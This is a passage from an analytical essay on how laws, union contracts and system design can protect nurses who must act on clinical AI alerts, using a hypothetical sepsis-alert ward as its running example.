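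Newsom gave this as a reason for his veto. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he also thought the "solely" test impractical. The word "solely" weakened the bill for nurses too, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason for a penalty. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, points out that his veto message did not discuss the ban on the superseding-cause defence. His stated objections therefore do not rule out a new bill that contains only that ban, or one in which a panel of clinicians judges disputed overrides. The Commissioner's office had estimated that AB 2575 would cost it $3 million to $7 million a year, so cost would remain an issue.

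The federal bill would face the same problem, because the Labor Department would enforce its ban on punishment. The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional overrides a system, except in cases such as malpractice suits. This would make it harder to apply a target like naviHealth's, but it could also make it harder for a hospital to discover that one nurse rejects a lot of good advice. Under the break-even rule, rejecting good advice can do more harm than the software's own mistakes.

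California workers did gain one related protection when Newsom signed SB 947. According to Holland & Knight, the law will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone, starting in July 2027. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for overriding too often, her manager would need other evidence before punishing her, but could still punish her for the overrides themselves. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for that year, and that the two they lost concerned health workers.

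### Union contracts

Unions can also negotiate protection directly with employers. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement between the health company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions as the first comprehensive effort by a major American healthcare employer to give workers a voice in AI at every stage. Early review may keep a bad system out of a hospital, but it does not protect a nurse who has to decide whether to follow one already in use.

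In February 2026, about 4,200 nurses at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals ended a 41-day strike with a contract that included their first safeguards against AI, according to WHIO's *Largest nurses strike in New York City history ends*. In November, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had also won AI protections in their new contract.

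One practical advantage of a contract over AB 2575 is that the union and the employer could choose an arbitrator with clinical experience to settle disputes about discipline. Many American union contracts already send these disputes to an arbitrator both sides have accepted. But a contract binds only the employer that signed it, so it cannot stop a software company from arguing in court that the nurse should have known better.

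## How should human-machine teams be designed when use is compulsory?

Laws and contracts can protect a nurse who disagrees with a machine, but her daily work with it depends more on how engineers designed it and how her employer runs the ward. Most design advice assumes she can choose whether to rely on the machine.

Suppose a hospital installs software that checks patients' records for early signs of sepsis. When an alert sounds, a nurse must examine the patient within fifteen minutes, then take blood and call a doctor. Joan works on a surgical ward with 20 alerts a day, and on average four of the 20 patients have sepsis. Twelve of the alerts are for patients who had an operation within the last day, and only one of those twelve has sepsis, because an operation can itself raise the pulse and temperature. Of the other eight patients, three have it. Joan has noticed this and distrusts alerts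 about patients fresh from surgery, but she takes their blood anyway because the rule makes no exception for them.

### Where trust-based design breaks down

Designers who follow the usual method would start with what Joan sees and what she learns in training. Lee and See advised them to show operators the automation's past performance, to show its intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and to teach operators how reliable it is likely to be. They wanted trust to be appropriate rather than as high as possible. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) set out to foster trust in new air traffic management systems. Trainers can also work on trust directly. An article in The Psychologist about people who supervise unmanned vehicles suggests that some recruits would benefit from prompting to trust automation more, and others to trust it less.

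All this advice assumes that operators' reliance will change when their trust does. Suppose the hospital adds a panel showing that only one in twelve alerts about newly operated patients is right. Joan's colleagues, who had believed the alerts, now doubt them as much as she does. Given the choice, they would probably skip many of those blood tests. Under the rule they still take blood from all 20 patients, so the panel has corrected their trust without changing what they do.

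Raising trust would achieve even less, because the nurses already respond to every alert, and it could do harm. Sixteen of the 20 patients do not have sepsis, but one of them may be bleeding internally, which also raises the pulse. A nurse who is sure the alert is right may not look for another cause. In the pasteurisation experiments, operators watched automation less when they trusted it, though Patton's review suggests this link is modest. Explanations carry a similar risk. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, supports using explanations in some settings but warns that they can give people a false sense of security and make them less able to sense for themselves that something is wrong.

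Distrust normally protects people from a bad machine because they stop using it. Joan cannot stop, so her distrust has to show in some other way. *Trust in Automation* (Robert Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses "antitrust" for workers' certainty that their technology will fail and they will have to work around it. When researchers asked weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology, many answered at once, "Never!" Joan might record a 2.40 examination as 2.10, much as Polish job counsellors entered answers that suited them. Or she might do everything the rule demands, spend hours a day on tests she thinks pointless, and go home worn out, though that strain is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

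### Is trust a useful goal for engineers?

Matthew Bolton, a human factors engineer, argues in *Trust is Not a Virtue* (2024) that trust is a poor goal for engineers. He points out that researchers have defined it as a belief, an expectation, an attitude, an intention, a behaviour and a personality trait. An engineer whose client asks for "more trust" cannot tell whether she has delivered it until someone picks one of these definitions, and a display that changes an attitude may not change a personality trait. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) describes the same confusion in experiments on AI, which use terms such as "calibrated trust", "appropriate trust" and "reliance" for overlapping ideas.

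The title of Bolton's article also makes a point that matters more when use is compulsory. Trust is worth having only if the system deserves it and it leads to something good. On Joan's ward trust has little effect, so a hospital would gain little by spending money to raise it among nurses.

Researchers who still use the concept of trust mostly accept that a single score is too crude a measure of it. Wood uses work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups, which describe whether someone or something is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A weapon may hit its targets reliably but take no account of civilians nearby, so there is no single answer to whether soldiers "trust" it. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers examine trust too narrowly and should study it more often in natural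 settings.

These replies show why Joan's hospital should keep asking about trust, but they do not overturn Bolton's argument against making it a design goal. If the hospital asked nurses separately whether the software can find sepsis and whether it is reliable for patients fresh from surgery, Joan would answer yes to the first and no to the second. Her second answer would lead the hospital to a real fault.

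Some engineers have made automation safe without first gaining people's trust. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) points out that people can use a system safely without trusting it. It describes Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The system is credited with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Its designers put three requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until a pilot would already have pulled up, so it seldom interferes.

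Auto GCAS still depends on pilots' trust, because they can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots do so. The waiting rule would also be hard to copy in a hospital. Engineers can calculate the last moment when an aircraft can still avoid the ground, but sepsis has no such moment. If an alert sounded only after a good nurse would have called the doctor, it would spare Joan most of the false alarms but lose most of the benefit of an early warning. Her hospital has to accept some false alerts, so its designers have to give nurses a good way to handle them.

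### Letting operators adjust the output

The best-tested alternative is to let people change what the machine produces. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. The researchers offered them a statistical model, told them it was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentile points, and had them decide beforehand whether to use it or only their own judgement.

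| How far participants could move each of the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

People wanted some control over the model but did not seem to care how much. They made better predictions when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it. In another experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think that the model predicted better than they did.

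The main result, that more people choose a model they can adjust, does not help an employer who has already made the choice for them. People's greater satisfaction with adjustable models may carry over to compulsory systems, although the study did not test one. But if a prediction is wrong by 17.5 points and a person can move it by only 2, the error will still be at least 15.5 points. An employer could therefore let staff make small adjustments that leave them more satisfied but correct little of the error.

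Letting Joan adjust the sepsis software's decisions is useful only if the adjustment is large enough to correct the fault she knows about. Suppose the software scores each patient's risk out of 100 and raises an alert at 60. If Joan could move scores by 2 points, she could cancel an alert at 61, but a patient who had just had surgery and scored 85 would still need a blood test. The hospital could instead require her to examine every patient within fifteen minutes but let her postpone the blood test by an hour if the patient has just had surgery and shows no other sign of sepsis. She would then examine the patient again.

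For example, suppose an examination takes 5 minutes, and the blood test and telephone call take 20. In ten days the ward has 120 alerts about patients who have just had surgery, and 10 of these patients have sepsis. Suppose nurses postpone the test for 90 of the 110 patients without sepsis. They also postpone it by mistake for one of the 10 with sepsis, whom they identify at the second examination.

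| Over ten days | Blood test at every alert | Test can wait for newly operated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 200 |
| Blood tests | 200 | 110 |
| Nursing time | 83 hours | 61 hours |
| Patients with sepsis who wait an extra hour | 0 | 1 |

The change saves 22 hours of nursing and spares 90 patients a needless test, but one person with a life-threatening illness gets treatment later. The hospital might reasonably keep the strict rule. The break-even rule, with each kind of error weighted by how much harm it does, would help the hospital decide, as long as the hospital also counted what nurses could do for other patients in those 22 hours.

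### Designing for interdependence

Joan can also influence an alert before it sounds. In *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021), Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw connect trust with how people and machines depend on each other to do a job. With other colleagues, they had already developed Coactive Design, a method in which designers break the job into steps and ask, for each step, who can do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. These needs fall under observability (being able to see what the other is doing), predictability (being able to anticipate what it will do next) and directability (being able to change what it does).

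A designer who applied the method to the sepsis alert might produce something like this:

| Step | What the software contributes | What Joan contributes | What the design should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Checks every record every few minutes | Sees that a patient is confused or grey | A button that puts a patient on closer watch |
| Interpret the change | Compares the readings with those of past patients | Knows that the patient has just had an operation | A box for the time of the operation, which changes the readings that count as normal |
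| Respond | Raises the alert | Examines the patient and takes blood | A list of patients close to the threshold, so that she can plan her round |

The list of patients close to the threshold makes the software more predictable. British signallers had no such preview of the routes their automation would set. Those who found the automation more predictable intervened less.

The button and the box change which alerts Joan gets, so they let her direct the software even if she must act on every alert. Polish counsellors also steered their software, but they did it secretly by entering false answers. Joan would enter true information that the hospital could check. If nurses cannot refuse a machine's output, giving them an honest way to improve its input may be the most valuable thing a designer can do.

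Coactive Design has had one public success. In 2013 the US defence research agency DARPA held a Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries guided simulated robots through three disaster-relief tasks. The team from Johnson's institute used the method and came first. It is impossible to tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The team had also written the robot's software and chosen how to work with it, and no comparable result exists for people who must use a system that someone else bought.

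A later framework, *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, adds trust to the method. In it, whether a person and a machine can share a task depends on each one's competence and willingness, and on external factors. A hospital rule could count as an external factor, so designers could use the framework to record that Joan responds to an alert because she has to. Analysing a job this way does not show that the resulting design works better.

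### Finding a system's limits

Joan learned about the software's weakness from months of needless blood tests. Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2013 that workers should be able to explore a system to find out where it works and where it fails. For Joan, this could be a practice mode that replays last year's patients, with names removed and diagnoses known. She could raise a patient's pulse, move the operation back a day, and see when the alert appears.

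Telling nurses the error rates may not be enough, because trust depends heavily on subjective factors that do not always follow a system's actual reliability (Walker et al., 2023). A nurse who once saw a patient die after the software missed a case may not believe a leaflet, and might learn more from fifty replayed cases. A practice mode can also show rare failures. People who have to use a system often see its everyday behaviour, but they could go years without seeing how it responds to a wrong reading from a thermometer.

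A related idea is to show people failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice, but many still did not check everything. The trainers chose the failures, so the experiment does not show that people would find the important ones by themselves.

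The blood tests are still compulsory for Joan even if she knows the software's limits. But knowing them would make her more likely to look for bleeding when an alert sounds for a patient who has just had surgery, and would give her something precise to tell the people who maintain the software.

### Responding to the operator's goals

Joan may be pressing on a wound in bed 4 when the software correctly raises an alert for bed 9, and she has fifteen minutes to get there. Neither more accurate software nor better calibrated trust would help her then.

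*Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) addresses this kind of conflict. Lee ran the pasteurisation experiments and wrote the 2004 review with See. He and Chiou now argue that designers should make automation responsive, rather than aim to maximise or calibrate trust. Responsive automation adjusts to what people are trying to do. They also argue that designers should study how people influence automation as well as how it influences them. As automation becomes more capable, they think its ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

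Responsive software would give Joan a button to say that she cannot leave her patient. Pressing it would stop her fifteen-minute countdown and send the alert to the nearest free nurse, or to the doctor on call if no nurse was free. If Joan had to direct the software instead, she would have to work out who should take over while caring for her patient.

Responsiveness remains a proposal, because Chiou and Lee reviewed existing research and offered a framework. It also raises the question of whose goals count. The controller that Akash and colleagues built responded to its users from one building to the next, but the engineers had already decided how much accuracy to give up for speed. If Joan's hospital programmed the software to pass on her alerts only when doing so would not raise staffing costs, the software would be responding mainly to the hospital.

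### Operators as handlers

Wood would change the operator's job as well as the software. He wants people who work with opaque AI, especially in war, to think of themselves as its handlers rather than its users, as a soldier handles a combat dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but after months of training together he can tell when it is likely to misbehave. Roff and Danks had suggested specialist handlers for autonomous weapons; Wood works out what they would do at each stage:

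1. While engineers train the system, its future handlers take part. They learn what data it uses and what mistakes it makes, and they try to trick or "break" it.
2. In the field, the handler decides whether the system is safe and lawful to use in the conditions of the moment. An officer may order a strike, but the handler must halt it if the system would put civilians at too much risk.
3. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in how they retrain the system.

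The handler is responsible for what the system does throughout. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial of it.

On Joan's ward, two or three nurses would work with the software for some months before the rule took effect. They would test it on records of patients who had just had surgery, and would probably find the false alerts before anyone drew blood needlessly. They could also suspend alerts for those patients if the software started giving false ones, and would join the review after a missed case.

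The handler role suits compulsory use better than most of the alternatives, because a handler can be ordered to work with a system and still have authority to stop it. But the authority has to be real. If Joan is responsible for the software's mistakes but expects a reprimand whenever she suspends it, the hospital has made her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

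Wood's argument is weaker where it relies heavily on familiarity. He thinks people who work closely with a system develop a "gut feeling" for when it will go wrong. Yet he concedes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but are not always as good at predicting their behaviour. Familiarity could therefore raise a handler's trust faster than her ability to predict errors. The hospital could check this by asking handlers to predict which alerts will prove false and comparing their predictions with the blood results.

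Attachment is another risk, which Wood discusses at length. A bomb-disposal soldier once ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. Nurses will probably be less attached to an alert, but those who spent months improving the software might be slow to admit that it was still poor. Wood also recognises that a mistake in networked software, unlike a dog's, can spread to many machines at once. If the software runs on forty wards and Joan suspends it on hers, it will keep running with the same fault on the other thirty-nine, so handlers need a quick way to warn one another.

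He also wants handlers to view the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is one. A hospital can require Joan to act on an alert, but requiring her to regard the software as a colleague would be asking a lot. The other parts of the proposal would work even if she didn't.

### Proof before the rule

A hospital that makes nurses act on an alert removes one of the usual checks on bad software, which is that people stop using it. Before introducing such a rule, the hospital should have good evidence from its own patients that the software works.

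*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a model made by Epic Systems that hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but the study measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays but missed 67 per cent of the stays in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model. If a hospital had relied on Epic's figures and required its nurses to act on the old version's alerts, much of their work in response would have been useless.

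Aviation demands much stronger proof. Hobbs and Li put the standard for civil aircraft electronics at roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion, which engineers normally measure in flight hours. They admit that nobody can yet prove that a neural network meets such a standard. They think the most likely route to approval in the near future is to have a simpler program that engineers fully understand check the complicated one and correct it when necessary. Auto GCAS checks and corrects a human pilot in a similar way. A hospital could borrow the idea by letting the sepsis model suggest a blood test for any patient, but making the test compulsory only if the patient also has the signs on a short, published list. Joan could then check for herself whether she had to comply.

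### Time to check and protected reports

A nurse who is free to postpone a blood test needs time to examine the patient before she can make good use of that freedom. On Joan's ward the 20 examinations take 100 minutes a day, so the hospital has to include those minutes when it decides how many nurses the ward needs. Polish job counsellors could change any profile, but their interviews were too short for them to tell which ones were wrong. More time should improve checking where people check poorly because they are short of time, although a frightened nurse with an extra ten minutes might still defer to the software.

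Joan also needs a safe way to say that an alert looks wrong. Aviation again has a working model, a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976 for American pilots and controllers to report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. Because the regulator does not run the scheme, people need not report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. Subpostmasters had no such protection when they reported Horizon's faults to the Post Office, which was also demanding money from them.

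In the hospital, Joan could press a button marked "I doubt this alert" before she takes blood. The report would go to a safety team, and her manager could not use it to discipline her. She would still comply, so her report would not make patients wait longer.

These reports would also give the hospital the figures it needs for the break-even rule. The laboratory will confirm within a day or two which patients had sepsis. Suppose that in ten days nurses doubt 90 of the 110 false alerts about newly operated patients, and 1 of the 10 correct ones. They have caught 82 per cent of the software's mistakes and would have wrongly rejected 10 per cent of its good advice. The hospital could use those figures to decide whether to let nurses postpone the test, and collecting them would put no one at risk. One month's data from one ward would be limited evidence, since they would include only about 30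 correct alerts about patients fresh from surgery.

This scheme is a proposal. Aviation has long used confidential reporting, but pilots mostly report particular events, and a nurse who met twelve doubtful alerts a day might soon tire of pressing the button. The hospital could instead ask about a random fifth of the alerts.

### Measuring trust, discretion and use separately

Hospital managers usually see only how quickly nurses respond. To learn anything about the software from the nurses, they need at least two further measures. They can ask nurses what they think of the alerts, preferably for each type of patient, and they can ask what would happen to someone who did not follow one. Suppose two wards gave these results:

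| | Joan's ward | A medical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom nurses examined within fifteen minutes of an alert | 98% | 98% |
| Nurses who trust most of the alerts they get | 20% | 75% |
| Nurses who think they could question an alert without penalty | 10% | 80% |

A manager who read only the first row would conclude that the software was equally welcome on both wards. It may be welcome on the medical ward, where most nurses trust the alerts and feel able to question them. On Joan's ward, her manager can learn almost nothing about trust from the response rate and should compare the alerts with the laboratory results. If the nurses are right about the software, the hospital should repair it or relax the rule for patients fresh from surgery. If they are wrong, they need better information, and the practice mode would be a sensible place to start.

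The answers about penalties also need checking, because nurses who fear their manager may be afraid to say so on a form. An independent team should collect the answers and look at what happened to the last few nurses who delayed a test. Managers should not have a target for the trust score. Joan's manager could most easily meet such a target by letting nurses know which answer he wanted, and the hospital would then stop hearing about the patients for whom its software works badly.
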